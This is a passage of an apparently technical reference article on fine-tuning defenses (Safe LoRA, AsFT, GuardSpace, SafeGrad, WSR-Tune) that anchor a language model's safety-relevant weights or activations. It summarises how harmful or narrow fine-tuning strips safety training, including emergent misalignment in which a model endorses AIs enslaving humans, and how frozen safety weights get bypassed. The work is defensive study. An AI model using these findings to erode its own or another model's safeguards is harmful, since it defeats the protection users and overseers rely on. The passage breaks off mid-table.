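# Fine-tuning defenses that anchor a language model's safety-relevant weights or activations

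## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training, and what can be held fixed?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task or in one domain. For example, it can turn a general-purpose chatbot into a legal assistant or a sorter of customer complaints. Most models that companies adapt this way have already been through safety training, which gave them stable tendencies across many prompts, such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly. Fine-tuning can weaken these tendencies, often without anyone intending it. Anchoring defenses try to prevent this by keeping the model's weights, output probabilities or internal activations close to their earlier values while it learns the new task.

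A language model is trained in at least two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the pretrained model, which can continue almost any passage but behaves erratically as an assistant. Instruction and safety training then teach it to answer questions and decline dangerous ones. The resulting model, before any further adaptation, is the starting model, and fine-tuning it for a particular task or domain is specialization. Researchers use "base model" for both the pretrained model and the starting model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use it for the pretrained model in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, whereas Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use it for the instruction-tuned model they fine-tune in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

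Fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of a prompt x and the response y that the developer wants. The loss for each pair is −log p(y | x), which is small when the model gives y a high probability. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers in the model's matrices, to lower the average loss. The loss has no term for refusals or honesty, so it does not reward the model for keeping a disposition that the task examples never exercise.

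Changing every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so many developers and most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BAᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices with r columns each, and r is the rank of the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, but at rank 32 LoRA learns just 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Switching off the adapter (the BAᵀ part) restores the starting model, so a defender can compare old and new behaviour with one extra pass through the same network, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

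### How dispositions get lost

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the model harmful requests and had a second language model judge the replies. The attack success rate, the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was aggressive, with five passes over the data and updates to every weight, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0. With LoRA, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. A developer who sees no problem after a small LoRA run therefore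 can't conclude much about a larger one. Researchers disagree about why harmless examples have this effect.

Fine-tuning weakens safety training more when the data includes harmful examples, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports for Llama 2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment and code data. The share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data is the contamination rate, which many researchers call the poison ratio. *Panacea* (2025) uses 10% by default. Researchers usually report a harmful score and task accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier labels harmful, so lower is safer. Task accuracy measures performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for.

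*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) reports results for Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, before and after fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to be labeled positive or negative. After 20 passes over 1,000 training examples, the harmful score rose from 35.0% to 43.7% at a contamination rate of 10%, and to 54.6% at 50%. Task accuracy rose from 94.0% to above 97% in both cases, so a customer who checked only the task would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded.

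The 35.0% is below the 43.0% that the model scored as released. Entesari and Fazlyab had given it extra safety training before they began, so the 10% contamination did little more than undo that training. On the two other models they used, the extra training raised the harmful score (for Llama 3.1 8B, from 55.3% to 78.6%). *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.8% for Llama 3.1 8B on the same task, also at 10% contamination. Models, test prompts and training settings differ between experiments, so harmful scores can be compared only within the same experiment.

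Fine-tuning on data that is bad in one narrow respect can make a model behave badly in many others, an effect Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the starting model. With the later GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for it, say for a security class. This led Betley and colleagues to hypothesise that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content.

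The GPT-4o models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the same team fine-tuned to comply with such requests did comply, but didn't show comparably broad bad behaviour. A harmful score can therefore miss emergent misalignment, so researchers use a different measure. A judge model rates answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

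Rates obtained this way depend as much on the training data as on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% rate on eight selected questions fell to 6% on a wider set of 48. Kaczér and colleagues found 0.08% misaligned answers from Qwen2.5 7B before fine-tuning, 4.0% after insecure code, and between 20% and 26% after subtly bad medical, legal or security advice, with a single run for each. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found 5.9% after fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of aesthetic preferences, so a rate of a few percent is poor evidence that the training data was malicious.

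In the widest comparison so far, from November 2026, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They scored each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low score may reflect LoRA more than the model itself, since the adapters left the part that mixes information between words untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Insecure code, the dataset that made the phenomenon famous, scored 0.00 on the usual eight questions across these models, although discriminatory answers rose by 0.18 on the longer test.

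### Who can apply a defense, and when

An honest developer who fine-tunes a model for a specialized task can use any defense, because they choose the data, run the training and want the model's existing safety behavior to survive. The risk is that fine-tuning weakens this behavior by accident, so a defense only has to be affordable and avoid hurting performance on the task.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a harder position. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains its own model on it, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. The data may be harmless, carelessly assembled or deliberately harmful. Lu and colleagues assume that the company can't access the customer's private data when it designs its defense, and has only some dangerous prompts of its own, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. But the company controls the training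 run and can add any penalty to the loss. Its constraints are partly commercial. Kaczér and colleagues argue that providers will have little reason to adopt a defense that makes their customers' models noticeably worse at the job.

Anyone who holds a model's weights also controls its fine-tuning. An honest holder can choose to apply any defense, but a hostile one will leave it out or delete it from the training code, so protection against a hostile holder has to be built into the weights before release. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which a provider mixes safe answers behind a secret prefix into the customer's data, then puts the same prefix in front of every later request. This defense does not work when users run the model themselves, because it depends on the provider controlling both the training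 data and the requests.

Surveys of the field, including *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and one by Li and colleagues, sort defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Defenses that act before fine-tuning change the starting model so that later training does less damage. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires extra work only once, however many customers then fine-tune the model. Defenses that act during fine-tuning change the loss, the weight updates or the data, which requires extra work on every run. Defenses that act afterward repair the finished model, for example by editing its LoRA update. Nguyen and colleagues see an advantage for providers in repairing the model, because it gives them control over the model they release, while defenses at the other stages may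 work only under particular training settings.

### What an anchor can hold

An anchor is whatever a defense keeps close to its value in the starting model. Often the defense does this with a penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance from the starting model

The number λ sets how much task learning the defender will give up to keep the model close to the original. The defender can measure the distance between the old and new models' weights, outputs, or activations. Activations are the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a prompt.

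The simplest way to anchor weights is to penalize every change equally, but that also restrains the changes the task needs. Many methods therefore look for a safety subspace, a set of directions in weight space (or activation space) assumed to carry the safety behaviour. They then use projection to split each update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. For example, suppose there are two weights, the update is v = (2, 1), and the only safety direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of v and u is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of v along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to u. For a subspace with several directions, let the columns of a matrix U be directions that span it, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The inside part is then UUᵀv and the outside part is v − UUᵀv.

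Which part of the update to keep depends on what the subspace represents. SaLoRA, one of the methods in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison, computes a safety direction and removes it from every training step, which in the example leaves (0.8, −0.6). SafeLoRA, another of the methods, projects the finished update of selected layers onto a subspace it treats as safety-aligned, which would leave (1.2, 1.6). Both methods use projection, but SaLoRA would discard the part of the update that SafeLoRA keeps, so the result depends on how a method finds its subspace.

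Researchers usually find such a subspace with singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a non-negative size, called its singular value. Keeping the k pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest rank-k approximation of the matrix, and their directions span the subspace. Nadaf, for instance, collected the differences between a model's activations on prompts that framed the speaker as reckless and on prompts that framed the speaker as careful, then kept the top four directions out of 5,120.

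Outputs are probabilities over the next token, a token being a word or piece of a word, and the standard distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the starting model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If fine-tuning shifts this to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence of the new model from the old is

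0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

A shift to 0.8 and 0.2 would give a divergence of only 0.04, and no shift would give zero. The order of the models matters, since measuring from the old model to the new one gives 0.37 for the same change to even odds. A KL penalty adds λ times this divergence to the loss. Kaczér and colleagues use λ = 0.1 and compute the divergence on the fine-tuning data itself, so their penalty covers dangerous prompts only if the customer's data contains them. It also resists wanted and unwanted changes in output alike. Entesari and Fazlyab stress that a penalty on an average can also miss large changes on a few prompts. If 5% of safety prompts get worse by 2 units and the rest don't change, the average moves by just 0.1.

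Activations offer more choice about what to hold fixed. LDIFS, a method that Kaczér and colleagues test, penalizes the squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the fine-tuning data, measured at every fifth layer. Lu and colleagues anchor only the last activation before the model picks its next token, and only for a few dangerous prompts, eight by default. A defender can also monitor a single persona direction, a direction in activation space that tracks a character trait. To find the "evil" direction, Kaczér and colleagues take the model's average activations when it answers under instructions to be evil and subtract its average activations under instructions to be helpful. Preventive steering, the corresponding defense, adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the training data pushes the weights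 less in that direction.

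## How do methods confine weight updates to protect safety?

Researchers confine weight updates in two opposite ways. Some let the weights move only along the difference between the starting model and the pretrained model, which they assume is what safety training added. Others block movement in directions associated with harmful prompts and let fine-tuning change the weights in any other direction. Both groups report large drops in harmfulness scores, which is possible because they compute their subspaces from different quantities (weights, activations or gradients).

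### Following the weight difference

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two sets of weights that most publishers of open models release, those of the pretrained model and those of the starting model. For each layer they subtract one from the other:

V = W_start − W_pretrained

Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning then produces an update ΔW for the layer. To find the part of ΔW that lies along the weight difference, they multiply it by a projector:

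Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The columns of ĈΔW are combinations of the columns of V, and they are the closest such combinations to the columns of ΔW. Computing the inverse takes about two seconds per layer, so their main experiments use a version that is some 250 times faster:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The last step decides which layers to change. It compares each update with its projection:

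similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The numerator sums the products of matching entries in the two matrices, so the score is 1 when projection doesn't change the update's direction. If the score falls below a threshold τ, the method replaces the layer's update ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, it keeps ΔW.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 grade its replies to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. The grade rose from 1.058 to 4.66, and applying Safe LoRA to every adapted layer brought it back to 1.055. In a more realistic run, they mixed the 100 examples with 1,000 dialogue-summarization examples. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA projected only seven layers, about 11% of the total. The grade fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summaries' word overlap with reference summaries fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in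 about 35% of its layers, and its grade fell less, from 1.65 to 1.27. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tests Safe LoRA independently, and its findings are covered later with other comparisons of safety and task performance.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, object that editing some layers after training disrupts features that the layers learned together. They apply the constraint during training instead. AsFT splits every update into ĈΔW, using the exact projector, and the remainder (I − Ĉ)ΔW, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. It then penalizes the remainder:

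total loss = task loss + λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²

The method penalizes any part of the update that departs from the direction of the weight difference, but lets the update grow freely along that direction. The penalty's weight, λ, was set to 1, and any value from 0.1 to 10 worked in the experiments.

Their reason is a picture of weight space as a "narrow safety basin". Earlier work by Peng and colleagues had found that a safety-trained model stays safe under small random changes to its weights, then loses its safety abruptly beyond a certain distance. Yang and colleagues measured that distance along two chosen directions: d_aligned, the weight difference, and d_harm, the change that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. The basin is the set of steps (α, β) for which

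S(θ + α·d_aligned + β·d_harm) ≤ threshold

where θ stands for the starting weights and S for the attack success rate. It is narrow because the model tolerates much larger values of α than of β: 13 times larger for Llama-2-7B, 44 times for Qwen-2-7B and 67 times for Gemma-2-9B.

These measurements show that harmful fine-tuning reaches the edge quickly. They are weaker support for the penalty, which applies to movement in every direction perpendicular to the weight difference. Yang and colleagues point out that d_harm is almost exactly perpendicular to d_aligned, with a cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions (both cosines correspond to angles within half a degree of 90°), and their table omits harmless fine-tuning. Their ablation is stronger evidence, because harmful scores stayed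 high at every λ when they instead penalized the part of the update along the weight difference.

In their main comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for ten passes over 1,000 examples. The task was to sort AG News stories by topic, and the contamination rate varied from 0 to 20%.

| Harmful score (%) | Undefended | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
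| 5% | 16.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 17.60 | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| 15% | 24.40 | 4.20 | 6.80 |
| 20% | 46.80 | 20.00 | 6.00 |
| Average | 21.52 | 6.76 | 4.08 |
| Average task accuracy | 83.26 | 80.98 | 83.78 |

AsFT's lead in safety comes entirely from the 20% contamination rate. Over the other four rates, Safe LoRA is slightly safer, with an average harmful score of 3.45 against AsFT's 3.60, but it loses about three points of task accuracy. AsFT has a larger lead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its harmful score at 10% contamination was 14.4%, compared with 36.0% for Safe LoRA.

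Both methods need the pretrained weights, which a publisher may withhold. Yang and colleagues offer a variant for that case, which estimates the harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. On AG News, the variant averaged about 9%, compared with 14.8% without a defense and 3.2% for the standard version.

### What the projectors do to a square matrix

The following derivation is this reference's own, not Hsu and colleagues'. They adapted attention matrices, which in Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Suppose V is square and has full rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Then V has an inverse, and the exact projector simplifies:

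Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

The 4,096 independent columns of V span the whole space, which contains every update, so projecting an update changes nothing. A projector removes part of an update only if the columns of V span less than the whole space, as in the earlier two-weight example, where the safety direction was the single column (0.6, 0.8).

The fast version instead rescales directions without selecting among them. Let uᵢ be the output directions in V's singular value decomposition and sᵢ the corresponding singular values. VVᵀ has the same directions with squared singular values, so C multiplies the part of ΔW along each uᵢ by sᵢ²/‖V‖.

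If V has 4 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then ‖V‖ = 5. VᵀV has 16 and 9 on its diagonal, and its inverse has 1/16 and 1/9. The exact projector has 4 × 1/16 × 4 = 1 and 3 × 1/9 × 3 = 1 on its diagonal, so it is the identity. The fast version has 16/5 = 3.2 and 9/5 = 1.8 on its diagonal. If both rows of an update are (1, 2), the exact projector leaves them unchanged, while the fast version returns (3.2, 6.4) and (1.8, 3.6).

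Dividing V by 100 brings it closer to the scale of real weight differences. The exact projector is still the identity, but the fast version's values shrink to 0.032 and 0.018, which nearly eliminates the update. The similarity score stays at 0.96 because it doesn't depend on length, so it doesn't reflect the shrinkage.

The same thing happens in large matrices. For an n × n matrix, the multipliers sum to ‖V‖, so their average is ‖V‖/n, which is the root-mean-square size of an entry of V. Individual weights in such models are typically a few hundredths, and safety training changes them by less than that. The fast version should therefore nearly delete the update in any layer where it is applied, unless the update lies along the few largest directions of V.

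The measurements fit this prediction for the fast version. After training on harmful examples alone, with every adapted layer projected, the model had a harmfulness grade of 1.055, an attack success rate of 3.03% and a score of 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. The starting model scored 1.058, 3.03% and 6.31. Switching off the adapter would give the same result. The main results don't include a control that switches it off in the selected layers, which would show how much the weight difference contributes beyond the choice of layers.

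The prediction fails for the exact projector. An identity matrix would have left the grade at 4.66, but Hsu and colleagues measured 1.18, with 5.96 on MT-Bench. V may lack full rank in practice, or the computed inverse may be inaccurate. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, which makes inversion in ordinary floating-point arithmetic error-prone. The paper's main text gives no ranks, so the cause is unclear.

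AsFT also uses the exact formula. If Ĉ were the identity in every layer, the penalty would be zero and the model would have no protection, but the table above shows that it has some. If the code used the fast version, I − C would be close to I and the penalty close to λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty for moving any weight away from the starting model. This would also explain the ablation, because a penalty on CΔW would then penalize almost nothing. This explanation is a conjecture, but anyone with the code could check it quickly.

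### Staying away from harmful inputs

A layer multiplies each incoming activation x by its weight matrix W. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, a method that requires the update to W to add nothing to the layer's output when x comes from a harmful prompt. It doesn't restrict which outputs the update can produce for other inputs.

They first run 520 harmful prompts through the starting model and store the activations that enter each layer as the columns of a matrix X. Next they find the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, the directions that this matrix merely stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. An eigenvector q with eigenvalue zero is at right angles to every stored activation, because qᵀXXᵀq = ‖Xᵀq‖² = 0. These eigenvectors span the null space. With them as the columns of Q₀, the projector is

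P = Q₀Q₀ᵀ, and therefore PX = 0

GuardSpace places P between the adapter and its input, so the layer computes

output = (W′ + BAᵀP)x

For a stored harmful activation Px is zero, and the output is W′x whatever training does to A and B.

For example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only harmful activation. Then P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it maps (0.6, 0.8) to zero. Suppose the task produces the update from the earlier example, now as the single row (2, 1). Without P, this update would add 2 to the layer's output on the harmful activation. Multiplying the row by P gives (0.8, −0.6), which adds nothing there. On the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), the original and projected rows both add 1, so P doesn't change the update's effect on that input.

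GuardSpace also changes the adapter's initial values. LoRA normally starts with an adapter whose matrices multiply to zero. Zhang and colleagues instead apply singular value decomposition to W·XXᵀ, which ranks pieces of the original weights by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. The 128 weakest pieces become the initial adapter B₀A₀ᵀ. The frozen weights are set to W′ = W − B₀A₀ᵀP, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step.

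The guarantee covers only the prompts in the sample, and whether unseen prompts benefit has to be tested. Even for the sampled prompts, it preserves only the probabilities of the reply's first token, because later tokens produce activations that were not in X. A few hundred prompts can also contain more tokens than an activation has dimensions (4,096 in Llama-2-7B). XXᵀ may then have no eigenvalue that is exactly zero, so the implementer has to decide how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero.

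On GSM8K at 10% contamination, the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat was 56.0% undefended, 36.0% with Safe LoRA, 14.4% with AsFT and 3.6% with GuardSpace. Task accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 26.0% with AsFT. The comparison is a little uneven because GuardSpace used an adapter of rank 128 and the other methods used rank 8. On four other models, the average harmful score was 7.6% with GuardSpace, 11.7% with Safe LoRA and 13.2% with AsFT, so AsFT did worse than Safe LoRA on average.

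The projector provides most of the protection. Without it, the harmful score rose to 52.0%, whereas starting from an ordinary zero adapter raised it only to 5.2%. A random projector left attack success near 100% throughout training, so restricting the adapter isn't enough by itself. The harmful score fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4.4% with 220, but only to 3.6% with 520. One would expect this if unseen prompts mostly share directions that a few hundred examples already cover.

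Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly. They built the projector from toxic prompts about gender, nationality and religion, then tested the model on prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.59%, the same as for the starting model, compared with 3.82% for AsFT and 34.41% without a defense. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the ranking depends on the measure. GuardSpace had a worse harmful score than AsFT (18.8% against 12.7%) but a much better attack success rate (3.3% against 13.6%).

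*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also uses activations, but it keeps the adapter's added features orthogonal to the starting model's safety features. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tables because it did worse than every other defense in their tests. Preparing GuardSpace takes 17 to 25 minutes per model on one or two data-center GPUs, and training afterwards needs the same resources as ordinary LoRA.

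### Removing gradients that conflict with safety

Safe LoRA, AsFT and GuardSpace all compute their subspace once and keep it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, check for trouble at every training step instead. They compute two gradients, each a list of how fast a loss rises as each weight increases: g_task from the customer's data and g_safe from a set of 100 harmful prompts. The optimizer steps against a gradient. If g_task · g_safe is negative, a step that improves the task makes safety worse, and SafeGrad subtracts the part responsible:

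g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

With g_task = (2, 1) and g_safe = (−1, 1), the dot product is −1 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so g′ = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), which is perpendicular to g_safe. Without a conflict, g′ equals g_task. The optimizer then uses g′ + ρg_safe, with ρ = 1 by default, so each step also restores some of the safety already lost.

The safety loss is the KL divergence from the starting model to the current one, computed on the harmful prompts. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and SafeGrad does not constrain the first step. It can only respond after the model has begun to drift.

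Yi and colleagues found that the two gradients conflict more as the share of harmful examples grows. The cosine between them was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 film-review examples at contamination rates from 5% to 25%. Without a defense, the harmful score averaged 49.36% and task accuracy was 94.3%. With SafeGrad, the harmful score averaged 4.02% and accuracy was 93.7%. SafeGrad's harmful score changed little with contamination, from 3.3% at the lowest rate to 4.2% at the highest. Mixing safe examples into the data worked as well at 5% contamination, with a harmful score of 3.1%, but failed at 25%, where the score was 37.5%.

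Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, replace the single safety gradient with a small subspace. They report that safety gradients occupy only a few dimensions while task gradients spread over many, and that one example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with this subspace. If the columns of U span it, removing everything inside would leave

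g′ = g_task − UUᵀg_task

which costs the task little when U has few columns. They also prove that task training still converges while the drift in safety stays within a bound. *Safety at One Shot* describes a similar economy in repairing models after fine-tuning: a single safety example restored their safety, however many harmful examples had gone into the training.

SPF attributes lost safety, even on harmless datasets, to task and safety gradients that often point against each other, but SafeGrad's measurements show no such conflict on harmless data. If these measurements hold generally, the subtraction would seldom trigger for an honest developer, and any protection would come from the ρg_safe term. In either case, a step at right angles to the safety gradient is harmless only if it is small, because the safety loss is curved. The next section discusses this argument.

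### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

A simpler way to protect safety is to freeze the weights that matter most for it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that this fails because safety behaviour is spread over many weights, so training can undo it by changing the weights that aren't frozen. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates before freezing anything.

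They collect a layer's input activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, as the columns of a matrix H, and decompose HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, sorted by how strongly the safety data uses them. The rewritten matrix is

W̃ = WU

and multiplying by Uᵀ gives W back. They then add up the size of the safety loss's gradient for each entry of W̃ over the safety data, freeze the 10% of entries with the largest totals in each layer, and train the others on the task.

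Suppose a row of W is (2, 1) and the safety data mainly uses the direction (0.6, 0.8). With that direction and (−0.8, 0.6) as the new axes, the row becomes (2, −1). Freezing the 2 fixes the layer's response to (0.6, 0.8), but training can still change the −1. In the original coordinates, freezing either weight would leave the other free to alter that response. If WSR-Tune froze every entry belonging to a direction, it would forbid the same updates as a null-space projector for that direction. It is more permissive because it selects individual entries to freeze.

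Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and measured attack success on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that disguise or argue for a harmful request. Compared with undefended fine-tuning, WSR-Tune lowered average attack success from 20.8% to 6.9% and task accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates gave 9.2% attack success and 40.4% accuracy, so the new coordinates lowered attack success by a further 2.3 points and accuracy by a further 1.4. They helped far more on another safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, where attack success was 53.8% undefended, 34.0% with a tenth of the original weights frozen, and 14.7% with WSR-Tune. On the chat model, freezing only 1% of the new coordinates worked about as well as freezing 10%, which supports the claim that they concentrate what matters for refusals.

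Their comparison includes AsFT but not GuardSpace, SafeGrad or SPF. AsFT was slightly safer than WSR-Tune, at 5.3%, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 19.7%, less than half that of the undefended model. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, AsFT and an unrelated weight-editing defense both scored exactly 28.43%, perhaps because both had undone most of the task learning. That would be consistent with a penalty that constrains all weights equally. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, AsFT's accuracy was 71.6%, higher than the undefended model's 67.3%.

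### Why the two recipes can both work

Safe LoRA and AsFT multiply an update from the left, as in ĈΔW, which restricts the outputs it can produce. GuardSpace multiplies from the right, as in ΔWP, which restricts the inputs it responds to. An update can satisfy both constraints. For example, in the update with rows (0.48, −0.36) and (0.64, −0.48), each column is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), so AsFT's penalty is zero if the weight difference spans that output direction. The update also maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to zero, so GuardSpace would leave the update unchanged if that input were the harmful activation. The two subspaces have the same coordinates here, but one contains outputs and the other inputs. A gradient belongs to neither space because it has an entry for every weight in the matrix, and it changes as training proceeds.

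Developers can mathematically combine these constraints, and a later section describes a method that constrains weights and activations together. All these methods assume that some subspace encodes safety but little of the task. The next section describes several experiments that provide evidence against this assumption.

AsFT penalizes updates that depart from the direction of the weight difference even if they don't affect how the model processes harmful inputs, while GuardSpace permits such updates without limit. On GSM8K, GuardSpace's harmful scores stayed between 1.2% and 3.6% as contamination rose to 20%, while AsFT's climbed to 20.8%. Departing from that direction therefore can't be what destroys safety, and the narrow basin better describes what harmful fine-tuning does than where a model can safely go.

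## Is there a separate safety subspace to protect?

Weight-confining defenses work best if some directions carry safety behaviour and little else, because a defender could then protect those directions with almost no loss of task performance. The directions researchers have found to matter a great deal for safety also matter for other behaviour. Protecting them can still help, since partial separation may be enough.

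### Small parts whose removal destroys safety

The best-known evidence for a separate subspace comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for the smallest set of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13-billion-parameter sibling that serves safety alone. One of their scores estimates how much the loss would change if they set a weight w to zero:

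importance = |w × ∂loss/∂w|

They averaged this score separately over harmful requests paired with refusals and over ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. A second version applies singular value decomposition to a layer's outputs to isolate directions, rather than single weights, that refusals use and ordinary answers don't.

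Only about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the directions, met these conditions. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell only slightly. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the rest of the model, its safety held up only under minor fine-tuning. They suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

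Removing part of a model can show that the model needs that part to refuse, but not that preserving it is enough to keep the model refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score exceeds its compliance score, and each score is one weight times the same positive activation. The refusal weight is 3 and the compliance weight is 1. Setting the refusal weight to zero ends the refusals, but so does freezing it at 3 and raising the compliance weight to 4.

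Kim and colleagues report an even worse result for SN-Tune, a later method that freezes "safety neurons". On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average attack success was 9.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4% with SN-Tune. They chose learning rates separately for each method, so the freezing may not explain the whole difference.

### Removing the supposed safety directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on five open models: Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 1B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They built two candidate subspaces for each weight matrix. The first comes from the difference between the starting model and the pretrained model, which Safe LoRA and AsFT also use. That difference includes everything the model learned after pretraining, such as following instructions. To isolate safety better, they built the second from the change in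 weights after fine-tuning the pretrained model only on safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with safe and unsafe answers.

They then applied singular value decomposition to each difference and projected updates onto its top k output directions, with k smaller than the full dimension so that the projection removes something.

Each candidate subspace was compared with two controls of the same size. One used k directions drawn at random from the same weight difference, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix.

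In the first test, they fine-tuned each model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. The share of the update's squared length that remained rose in proportion to k. This share was the same for the candidate and control subspaces, and for both kinds of training, so neither kind changed the weights more along the supposed safety directions than along the controls.

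The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows results for two of the models with half of the directions kept. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K after the mathematics training, and harm is graded from 1 (safe) to 5 after the harmful training.

| Part of the update kept | Llama-3.2 1B accuracy | Llama-3.2 1B harm | Llama-2 7B accuracy | Llama-2 7B harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13% | 2.80 | 20% | 1.74 |
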